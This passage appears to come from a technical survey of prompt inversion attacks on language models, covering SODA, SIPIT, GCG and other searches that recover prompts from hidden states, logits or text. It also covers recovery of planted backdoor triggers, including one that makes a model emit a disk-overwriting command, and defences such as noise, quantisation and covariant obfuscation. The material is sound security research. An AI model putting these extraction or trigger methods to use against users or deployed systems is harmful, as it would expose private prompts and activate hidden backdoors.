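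The average number of checks would depend mostly on the remaining tenth of positions. If the classifier's ranking were useless there, each of those positions would take about 64,000 checks on Llama-3, and the overall average would be 6,400, far more than the 100 or so that vocabulary matching needs. It would be better to try the classifier's first few choices and then switch to a language model's ranking. If the harder tokens still took about 100 checks each, the average would be around 11.

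Ye and colleagues test a similar combination on text replies. When a recovered prompt makes the observed reply too improbable, the attacked model rewrites the reply several times and the inverter proposes a prompt for each version. The method then keeps the prompt that makes the observed reply most probable. This extra step ran for about 15% of the prompts and raised exact match from 6.65% to 7.05%. The gain may be small because all the proposals come from the same inverter.

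Suhail and colleagues also run their recovered prompts through the attacked model and compare the new reply with the old one. Matching replies are a weaker test of recovery than matching hidden states, because different prompts can produce the same reply. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2".

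## Inversion when only the model's outputs are visible

An attacker who has a model's weights but sees only its outputs can search for a prompt that reproduces those outputs, instead of training an inverter. The search is much harder than inverting hidden states, because the attacker cannot confirm one token before guessing the next. On GPT-2, the best method tested so far recovers most random five-token prompts from one set of logits, but hardly any ten-token prompts.

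### Searching for all the tokens together

In the earlier example with a three-token vocabulary, the prompt "a b" gave the states 1 and 2.6. An attacker who sees only the final state, 2.6, has to compare it with the final states of all nine two-token prompts.

| First token | Followed by a | Followed by b | Followed by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| b | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| c | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

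Only "a b" matches exactly, so the final state still identifies the prompt. But a close match no longer means that any token is right. The second-best prompt, "c a", is 0.2 away and wrong at both positions, while "a a" has the right first token and is 1.0 away. A search that changes one token at a time and keeps only improvements would get stuck at "c a", because changing either token alone makes the match worse.

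For ten GPT-2 tokens, the attacker is back to about $10^{47}$ possible prompts.

### What logits and text determine

The injectivity theorem covers hidden states, and a model could still lose information when it turns the last one into probabilities. The final normalisation discards the vector's mean and scale, and the softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows that this almost never makes two prompts indistinguishable. Write the next-token distribution as

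$$p(s)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{LN}(r(s))\big),$$

where $r(s)$ is the last hidden state, LN is the final normalisation and $U$ is the output matrix. As in the original proof, it is enough to find one parameter setting that separates two given prompts $s$ and $s'$. The appendix sets the first row of $U$ to $\mathrm{LN}(r(s))$, the second to $\mathrm{LN}(r(s'))$ and the rest to zero. If the two vectors point in clearly different directions, each has a larger dot product with itself than with the other, so $s$ makes the first token most likely and $s'$ the second. The rest of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues then carries over, along with its caveats about finite precision. In almost every model, the full logits for a single next token therefore determine the whole prompt.

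Text carries much less information, since a reply records only which token the model chose at each step. A large enough collection of replies would make up for this. If a model samples its replies under a hidden prompt $s^\star$, the average loss of another prompt $s$ on those replies is

$$L(s)=H+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{s^\star}\,\Vert\,p_s\big).$$

The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on $s$, and the second term is zero only when the two prompts give identical distributions. The original prompt is therefore almost surely the only one with the lowest loss. This assumes unlimited replies, but an attacker often has only one.

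### How SODA works

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduced SODA (sparse one-hot discrete Adam) for this problem. SODA uses the softmax mixture of token embeddings described earlier, and the attacker must choose the prompt's length in advance. With the settings for TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the search works as follows.

1. Give every vocabulary token a score of zero at each position, so that each input vector starts as the plain average of all embeddings.
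2. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax at temperature 0.05, run the mixtures through the model and measure how far its output probabilities are from the observed ones.
3. Take an Adam step on the scores, leaving out Adam's usual correction for starting its running averages at zero.
4. Multiply every score by 0.9.
5. Run the highest-scoring token at each position through the model. If these real tokens reproduce the output up to rounding error, stop and return them.
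6. Every 50 steps, set Adam's running averages back to zero. Every 1,500 steps, also replace the scores with small random values.

The search runs for up to 100,000 steps. Step 5 of the procedure checks the whole prompt as discrete tokens, so a false solution made of token mixtures cannot end the search.

### The ablation and the case against softmax mixtures

Skapars and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured exact match on 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens.

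| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Softmax mixture with none of these changes | 23.4% |
| Free embedding vectors | 24.6% |

Decay matters most, since without it the resets and the uncorrected steps do slightly worse than the plain mixture. It probably helps by stopping a wrong token from holding an early lead, which is otherwise a danger at such a low temperature. After 22 steps of decay with no other change to the scores, a lead of 2 shrinks to 0.2, and the ratio of the weights falls from $e^{40}$ to about 50.

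Leaving out Adam's correction mainly makes the steps larger. For a constant gradient and a learning rate $\gamma$, the uncorrected step at step $t$ after a reset is

$$\gamma\,\frac{1-0.9^{t}}{\sqrt{1-0.995^{t}}},$$

while the corrected one is always $\gamma$. The uncorrected step starts at $1.4\gamma$, peaks near $3\gamma$ after about 12 steps and is still $2.1\gamma$ when the next reset comes. A higher learning rate might therefore give part of the same benefit.

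The plain mixture scored almost the same as free embedding vectors, which counts against the claim by Qu and colleagues that vanishing gradients are an "intrinsic" weakness of softmax mixtures. If they were, the mixture should have scored much worse. This fits the earlier point that Adam makes up for small gradients. SODA also works on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, so the mixture can succeed in a deep model.

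It is unclear whether SODA's changes would make the mixture work on Llama-7B's hidden states, where Qu and colleagues saw it fail. The largest model in the SODA experiments has 3 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have tried SODA with hidden states at every position.

The ablation also doesn't show that mixtures are better than free vectors. Of decay, restarts and uncorrected steps, only decay needs token scores. A search over free vectors could use the other two, but the ablation doesn't include that version. The free-vector search also used SODA's learning rate of 0.065, although embeddings and scores are on different scales.

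### Comparison with other searches

Two of the rival methods search only over real tokens. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), best known for finding jailbreaks, uses the gradient at the current tokens to shortlist single-token substitutions, runs several hundred of them through the model and keeps the best. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), goes through the positions one at a time and builds each shortlist from gradients averaged over several random tokens at that position.

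The table compares all the methods on the same random prompts. The first two columns use the full logits of one output token, and the last uses the text of 25 output tokens.

| Method | Exact match, logits | Token accuracy, logits | Exact match, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| Qu and colleagues' method | 19.7% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% | 1.7% |
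| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| Trained inverter | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Each prompt length makes up a tenth of the test, so a method that recovered every one-token prompt and no others would score 10%. GCG and ARCA may have done little more than that. GCG still got 29% of tokens right, which suggests that it often stops at a partly correct prompt that no single substitution improves.

Qu and colleagues designed their method for hidden states at every position, which were not available in this comparison. Its second stage tried almost the whole vocabulary at each position, far more than the 20 candidates in the original, but it could evaluate a token only together with all the others, some of them wrong. In the three-token example, if the first stage ended at "c a", the second stage could find no improvement. The plain search over free vectors in the ablation did better than any of the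 rival methods, so it is the best alternative to SODA, whose lead over it is about threefold.

Random tokens also disadvantage the trained inverter, because they contain no patterns to learn. When Skapars and colleagues trained a text-only inverter on children's stories, it recovered 29.4% of other story excerpts exactly. SODA also does better on natural text, recovering 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of those from stories when given logits. A penalty on improbable text raised its recovery rate for stories to 98.1% but lowered it for random tokens to 75.3%.

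### Longer prompts

Exact match falls steeply after about five tokens.

| Model | Layers | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
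| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size affect the difficulty of inversion more than the number of parameters does. The two GPT-2 models are about equally hard to invert, which supports this, but the larger Qwen model is clearly harder than the smaller one. The evidence on vocabulary is weaker, because both models with the larger vocabulary are Qwen models and may be harder to invert for other reasons.

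The first and last tokens are the easiest to recover, and the middle ones cause most of the failures. The last token probably has the strongest influence on the next-token logits, which would explain why it is easy to recover, but Skapars and colleagues have no explanation for why the first token is.

With 100 random starts per prompt, SODA recovered some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens, including "Kitty tried again and again to squeeze the tap, but still no water came". The paper lists only successes, so the success rate at that length is unknown.

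Inversion is also slower without the intermediate states. A thousand SODA steps on a seven-token prompt take about 30 seconds on GPT-2 Small, and a search may need many thousands of steps. SIPIT recovered a 20-token prompt in roughly 30 seconds.

### How many logits the attacker needs

Some services return only the logits or probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Skapars and colleagues tested how much this restriction affects inversion on TinyStories-33M, using 1,000 steps and random prompts of one to three tokens.

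| Seen at each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 10 logits | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 logits | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

For a fixed number of logits, inversion works better when they all come from one output token than when they are spread over many. With 100 logits in total, it scored 91.8% when they came from one token, 86.2% from ten and 69.0% from a hundred. The top 100 logits work almost as well as the full set, partly because the logits depend on far fewer numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Nazir and colleagues use this property in their trained inverter.

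The extra logits seem to help mainly by guiding the search, since two were apparently enough to identify the prompt. With only the top two logits of one output token, SODA recovered just 4.4% of prompts, but whenever it found tokens that matched those logits, they were the original prompt.

For text, SODA assumes that the model always chose its most likely token, and it minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big[\max_{a}\,p(a\mid x'y_{<i})-p(y_i\mid x'y_{<i})\Big],$$

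where $x'$ is the candidate prompt and $y_i$ the $i$th token of the reply. The sum is zero when every observed token is the most likely one, and many prompts can achieve this. With one output token, 98.2% of the prompts that SODA accepted were wrong. The share fell to 15.0% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. Even then, SODA recovered only 16.5% of the prompts, so for very short prompts and long replies, the search fails more often than the text misleads it.

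### Backdoor triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, competitors received a model with 1,000 planted triggers and had to find them from the target text that each one produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the target text, but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity. Competitors who started from a planted trigger could often find another prompt that produced the target text more reliably, so a better search for effective prompts could lead away from the planted trigger.

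Logits avoid this problem, because the planted trigger reproduces them exactly. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same competition, SODA recovered six triggers exactly in under 1,000 steps each. One was "older filter then brands external", which makes the model output a command that overwrites a disk. Skapars and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The method also needs logits from when someone used the trigger, so it could help investigate a logged attack but not check a new model for unknown backdoors.

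Other tools are closer to that second task. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) covers backdoors that make replies longer and more expensive. It reports recovering a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

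### Personal data

SODA recovered little personal data from prompts of realistic length. Skapars and colleagues tested it on 5,000 synthetic prompts of 15 to 24 tokens, and it recovered none of them exactly. It put 139 of about 20,300 personal-data tokens (0.7%) in the right place, compared with 2.9% of the other tokens. Nine of the 139 came from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers.

An attacker would also struggle to use these fragments. Without an exact match, about 97% of the recovered text is wrong, and the final loss doesn't show which tokens are right.

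### Disputed outputs

Suppose a user complains publicly that a quiz model insulted their children, but doesn't reveal the prompt. The developer wants to know whether the model produced the insult. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) tested whether a search could settle such a dispute from the text alone. In 99% of cases, a genetic algorithm that started from copies of the disputed output found a prompt that made the output at least as likely as the original prompt did, but it never found the original prompt itself.

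Such a prompt proves that the model can produce the sentence, but it is poor evidence for the complaint that the model did so for this user. For example, GPT-2's probability of producing "Your face is ugly" was almost zero after a plain request for an insult, but 0.39 after a string of unrelated words and symbols that no quiz player would have typed.

A match would be much stronger evidence with logits. SODA never accepted a wrong prompt when it had the full logits, even when Skapars and colleagues set it to search for prompts of the wrong length. But someone who posts a screenshot of an insult is unlikely to have saved the logits, and a user who had saved them could more easily publish the prompt.

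### The prompt behind a dataset

An auditor may instead have thousands of replies that a model wrote under one hidden system prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the hidden prompt tells the model to love a certain animal, and the replies consist only of numbers. In theory, the replies contain enough information to identify the prompt, but GCG and two relaxation-based methods returned gibberish. Their prompts fitted the data better than no prompt, but none named the animal in 20 runs per method.

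The paper's own method, SALVE, optimises 128 free vectors in place of the system prompt. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, rather than projecting each vector to a token. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data. The animal appeared in the result in 18 of 20 runs. SALVE recovers the gist of the prompt, which is often enough for an audit, but not the exact wording.

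### Why a failed search proves little

When SODA finds nothing, it may be that no prompt produces the output, that the prompt has a different length, or that the search missed it. With text, the model may also have sampled a less likely token, which breaks the assumption behind the loss.

Skapars and colleagues propose using past success rates to interpret a failure. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so they conclude from a failed search, with 90% confidence, that no four-token prompt produced the output. That confidence depends on how plausible such a prompt was beforehand. If $q$ is the probability that one exists and $f$ is the method's success rate, then the probability after a failed search is

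$$\frac{(1-f)\,q}{(1-f)\,q+(1-q)} .$$

With $f=0.9$, a failed search lowers a probability of 50% to 9%, but a probability of 90% only to 47%. For ten random tokens on GPT-2 Small, $f$ is 0.002, so a failed search lowers 50% only to 49.95%. Most real prompts are longer than ten tokens, and a chat service usually adds its own system prompt. A developer who knows the system prompt can hold it fixed during the search, but still has to guess the length of the user's part and run a new search for each guess.

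## Noise, compression and unknown weights

Token-by-token inversion is accurate because the attacker can run candidate tokens through the same model and check which one produces the same state. Noise, rounding and unknown weights spoil this comparison. In published tests, noise and rounding rarely protected a prompt without also ruining the model's output, even though most of the attacks did not account for them. Schemes that disguise the weights along with the states do better but have had little testing.

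### How much noise SIPIT tolerates

Let $\Delta_t$ be the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens produce after the first $t-1$ tokens of the prompt, and let $e_t$ be the error in the observed state at position $t$. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the whole prompt if, at every position,

$$\lVert e_t\rVert < \tfrac12\Delta_t .$$

The correct token's state is then less than $\Delta_t/2$ from the observed one, and every other token's state is further away. In the earlier three-token example, the candidates after "a" gave the states 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6, so $\Delta_t=1$. If noise moves the observed state from 2.6 to 3.0, b is still the only token within 0.5. If noise moves it to 3.2, c is the only token within 0.5. Errors below the bound do not build up along the prompt, because SIPIT recomputes each state from the recovered tokens.

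Nikolaou and colleagues publish minimum distances for six models, such as 0.620 after the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These are not values of $\Delta_t$, because they compare prompts that may differ anywhere, while $\Delta_t$ compares prompts that differ only in their last token. Either quantity can be smaller. In the three-token example, "a b" and "c a" end only 0.2 apart, although prompts that differ only in their last token end 1 apart. But a random sample of 100,000 texts contains few pairs that differ only in the last token, so it can miss the closest ones and give a minimum larger than $\Delta_t$.

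The nearest published test appended every vocabulary token to only ten prompts. In the smaller GPT-2 test described earlier, the two closest of 1,000 next tokens were 4.64 apart on average after the last layer. With that gap, the bound would allow an error of length 2.3, or about 0.08 per coordinate. The allowed error would be smaller with the full vocabulary.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the error points straight at another token's state. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but its component towards any particular wrong state is only about $\sigma$. For Llama-65B's 8,192 coordinates, the bound requires $\sigma<\Delta_t/181$. But even at $\sigma=\Delta_t/10$, an attacker who picks the closest state would choose correctly more than 99% of the time, even if all 32,000 tokens were at the minimum distance.

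SIPIT accepts the first token within a fixed tolerance, so it cannot use this extra margin. At that noise level, the right state is about 9.05$\Delta_t$ from the observed one, and the closest wrong state is about 9.10$\Delta_t$ away. The noise changes both distances by more than the difference between them. An attacker facing noise should therefore score many tokens and choose the one with the best score.

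### Noise and rounding between servers

Qu and colleagues do choose the closest state, though from at most 20 candidates. They tested their attack on Llama-65B with each participant altering the states before passing them on, so an attacker who is the last of four participants receives states that three others have altered. They measured the damage to the model's output using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step.

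| Change to the states | Token accuracy | Names and key terms recovered in full | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 66.1% | 4.8 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 87.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=1$ | 79.5% | not reported | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 50.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 0.6% | 28.3 |

The stronger noise tripled perplexity but reduced the attack's success by only nine percentage points. Rounding to 8 bits hindered the attack about as much and damaged the text less. Only 4-bit rounding protected names, and it raised perplexity almost sixfold.

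Noise may hurt the user more than the attacker because it disturbs the computation for every generated token, and a wrong token stays in the text the model continues from. The attacker only has to tell a few candidates apart and has thousands of numbers to compare them with.

An attacker could also adapt to the noise. If only the last participant before the attacker added Gaussian noise, the best choice would be the prompt $x$ that maximises

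$$\log p(x)-\frac{\lVert F(E(x))-A\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $p(x)$ is a language model's probability for the text. Qu and colleagues use a language model to propose tokens, but they rank the proposals by distance alone. Including the probability should help with common words when the noise is strong, though not with flight numbers or passwords.

### Compressed weights and compressed states

Rounding a model's weights and rounding its hidden states are both called quantisation, but they affect inversion differently. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model. An attacker who has a copy of this model can run it and reproduce its hidden states, so rounding the weights does not hide the prompt.

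SIPIT's perfect recovery on models with 4-bit weights may not show that it tolerates noise, although Nikolaou and colleagues present it as evidence that it does. If the search used the same compressed models that produced the states, the right token would reproduce the observed state and there would be no noise. A test of noise tolerance would involve taking the states from the compressed model and searching with the original.

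Rounding the states destroys information but can leave enough to identify each token. If each state were a single number, rounding 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6 to the nearest even number would give 2, 2 and 4, making the first two tokens indistinguishable. But a real state has thousands of coordinates. At 4 bits each, 4,096 coordinates hold 16,384 bits, and 17 bits are enough to identify one token among 128,000.

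The rounding is also predictable, so an attacker who knows the scheme can round the candidates' states at the same points in the chain. The right token should then match almost exactly. Qu and colleagues do not describe doing this, so their 28.9% does not show that 4-bit states conceal the other tokens. An attacker who copied the rounding would probably do much better, since even 4-bit rounding made very few states identical in von Strauss's collision tests. However, those tests compared whole prompts, not alternative next tokens.

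### Four defences against a trained inverter

Dong and colleagues tested compressed weights and three kinds of random disturbance on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using prompts about mental health. They measured the loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | MMLU | Effect on the trained inverter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | F1 of 88.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 65% | F1 of 88.8% |
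| 4-bit weights | 62% | F1 of 88.6% |
| Dropout, zeroing at least 70% of the numbers in each state | near 25% | sentence similarity still above 70 |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings, $\sigma=0.01$ | below 40% | almost none |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings, $\sigma\ge0.05$ | near 25% | inversion fails |
| Laplace noise on the states, $\varepsilon=5{,}000$ | slightly lower | almost none |

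Laplace noise is a standard way to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about the input. Changing the input can alter the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. At $\varepsilon=5{,}000$, the limit is so loose that it guarantees effectively no privacy. As Dong and colleagues reduced the noise, the inverter began to recover the prompt before the model became useful again.

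The table covers only the inverter. Dong and colleagues also tried Token Basis Selection, their optimisation attack, against the Laplace noise, and it recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest level. The apparent conflict with Qu and colleagues' results may be due to how the two methods use the observed states. Token Basis Selection has 4,096 adjustable numbers for each position, as many as it observes, so it can fit the vector to the noise. It then takes the nearest token without checking it. Qu and colleagues' gradient search has the same freedom, but their final choice compares the states of real tokens, which can't be adjusted to fit the noise. The types of noise and the models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

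### When the attacker does not know the weights

People often run a fine-tuned version of an open model. A common fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. Qu and colleagues consider a case where the client gives each participant only the additions for its own layers. The attacker knows the original model but not how the client changed the earlier layers.

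Their attack alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Set the unknown additions to zero and invert the states as if the model were the original.
2. Hold the recovered prompt fixed and adjust the additions by gradient descent, so that the prompt's states move closer to the observed ones.
3. Invert the states again with the adjusted model, and repeat.

With five iterations, the attack recovered 85.4% of the tokens on Guanaco-65B, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama-65B, compared with 88.4% on Llama-65B itself. It recovered about 90% on two fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter models.

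These results do not show how much the alternation contributes, because Qu and colleagues give no score for step 1 alone. Fine-tuning may have changed the states very little. The adjustment could also hide errors, because the attacker could fit the additions to a wrong prompt. Even the smallest possible addition to one 8,192-by-8,192 matrix in each of 60 layers introduces 983,040 adjustable numbers, while a 100-token prompt supplies only 819,200 observed numbers. Fitting the same additions to many intercepted prompts at once would reduce this risk.

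Dong and colleagues assume an attacker with less information, who does not even know which model produced the states but can submit texts and observe the results. For each well-known model, the attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses that model's states and reconstructs them. The autoencoder accurately reconstructs states from derivatives of that model, but not from unrelated models. This method identified descendants of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly.

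The attacker then fine-tunes the base model to imitate the target's states and runs Token Basis Selection on the imitation. All F1 scores in the table use the same learning rate and basis. The targets were Llama-3.1, which Meta had trained further, and a medical model derived from Llama-3.

| Target | Prompts | Base model as substitute | Fine-tuned imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | Mental health | 32.1% | 43.4% |
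| Medical model | Coding | 18.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | Mental health | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | Coding | 15.6% | 16.7% |

With Llama-3's own weights, the same settings gave 90.6% on mental-health prompts and 76.2% on coding prompts. Imitation helped least on Llama-3.1 and on coding prompts, which differed from the general requests used to train the imitation.

A trained inverter transferred better between models. Dong and colleagues trained one on states from Llama-3.1 and applied it to Llama-3 without further training. It reached 78.6% on mental-health prompts and 40.6% on code. An attacker who can query the target model should usually train the inverter on that model.

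### Shuffling and splitting the states

Shuffling preserves the model's output because the client can undo it, but it leaves the values unchanged. Vocabulary matching defeats it by sorting both vectors before comparing them, or by comparing each candidate with every row. A defence has to change the values themselves or withhold some of the states.

*Cascade* splits the prompt's positions among several servers so that no server holds all the states. An attacker using vocabulary matching must therefore also guess the missing tokens, and each one multiplies the number of combinations by the size of the vocabulary. The protection depends on the servers not pooling their states.

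Splitting also hides the tokens a server lacks better than the tokens whose states it holds. The classifier attack described earlier recovers a token from a single state, because the state depends mostly on the token at its own position. A server could therefore probably still recover many of the tokens in its share without the neighbouring states.

### Covariant obfuscation

Adding noise to the states damages the output because later layers were trained on clean ones. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a system that transforms the weights to match the disguised data. It is designed for a client who sends prompts to a single cloud server.

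Before using the service, the client secretly renumbers the vocabulary and rearranges the model's embedding and output matrices to match. "Friend" might then be sent as the token that normally stands for "copper". The server receives only the renumbered prompt and returns a renumbered reply, which the client translates back.

The server could undo the renumbering by comparing the rearranged embedding matrix with the public one, so the client disguises the weights too. It adds noise to the embedding and output matrices and multiplies the weights by secret matrices $P$ and $Q$ with $PQ=I$. A state $x$ becomes $xP$, the next weight matrix $W$ becomes $QW$, and the keys cancel:

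$$(xP)(QW)=xW .$$

With single numbers, the client might double a state from 3 to 6 and halve the weight from 4 to 2, and the product would still be 12. AloePri also shuffles parts of the attention layers. Preparing the disguise takes about nine minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model and eight hours for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, but replies take almost no longer than usual.

Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek lost at most 3.5% in accuracy and that attacks recovered less than 5% of the tokens. Other models did worse. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 7.3 percentage points on a test of physical common sense, and an attack on the 14-billion-parameter version recovered 25.1% of the tokens.

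That attack adapts vocabulary matching to the weights. It multiplies pairs of weight matrices so that the keys cancel, then sorts the results and matches them with those from the public model, which reveals parts of the secret numbering. It works without an intercepted prompt, and what it reveals applies to every prompt the client sends until the client prepares a new disguise.

The fixed numbering is also a substitution cipher, so it preserves how often each token appears. An attacker who matched token frequencies against text from the same medical collection as the prompts had the right token among the top 100 guesses 16.5% of the time.

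Lin and colleagues also ran Dong and colleagues' optimisation attack, which recovered no tokens. This is weak evidence that AloePri is secure, because the attacker searched with the original model, whose states are in different coordinates from the disguised model's. Searching with the disguised model would only return the renumbered tokens that the server already has, so the attacker would still have to recover the numbering.

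Attention scores may offer a way to do that. The keys cancel when the model computes these scores, and when only the noise and the keys were used, the attack recovered 87.1% of the tokens from the scores. Shuffling the attention heads and the blocks within them reduced this to zero. But each head's scores stay close to those of some head in the original model, so an attacker could try comparing them without regard to order, much as sorting defeats shuffled states. Lin and colleagues don't describe such a test. They say AloePri aims to stop attackers with limited means and doesn't guarantee protection against the strongest possible attacker.

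### Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Lin and colleagues' comparisons show that testing a defence with an attack that isn't adapted to it can be misleading. SGT, a rival scheme, uses a trained network to add noise to the input embeddings. An attacker who took the nearest token recovered 11.1% of the prompt, but one who trained an inverter on SGT's noisy embeddings recovered 98.6%. For DP-Forward, which adds noise to states after the first layer, recovery rose from 37.8% to 77.1%.

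| Defence | How the attack allowed for it |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise and rounded states, tested by Qu and colleagues | No change described |
| The four defences tested by Dong and colleagues | No retraining on altered states described |
| Shuffled states | Sorted the numbers and compared every row |
| *Cascade* | Searched over the missing tokens |
| SGT and DP-Forward | Trained an inverter on disguised data |
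| AloePri | Matched weights, frequencies and quantities that the disguise leaves unchanged, but ran the optimisation attack on the original model |

Dong and colleagues' inverter mostly succeeded without retraining, so retraining it could only strengthen their conclusion. Retraining matters more where a defence appeared to work, as 4-bit rounding did.

### Encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without seeing the states, so none of these attacks would apply, but it is slow. These schemes handle additions and multiplications far more slowly than ordinary arithmetic does. A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the schemes have to approximate or compute through extra exchanges between the parties. According to Lin and colleagues, BumbleBee, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with splitting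 secrets between two parties, takes about eight minutes per token on Llama-7B, so a 100-token reply would take more than 13 hours.

Dong and colleagues recommend trusted hardware as a measure operators can adopt immediately. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a model in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. PipeLLM, one system of this kind, reduces throughput by less than 20% on models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. But the older processors in many existing data centres lack this protection, as do the consumer graphics cards that volunteers contribute to systems like PETALS.
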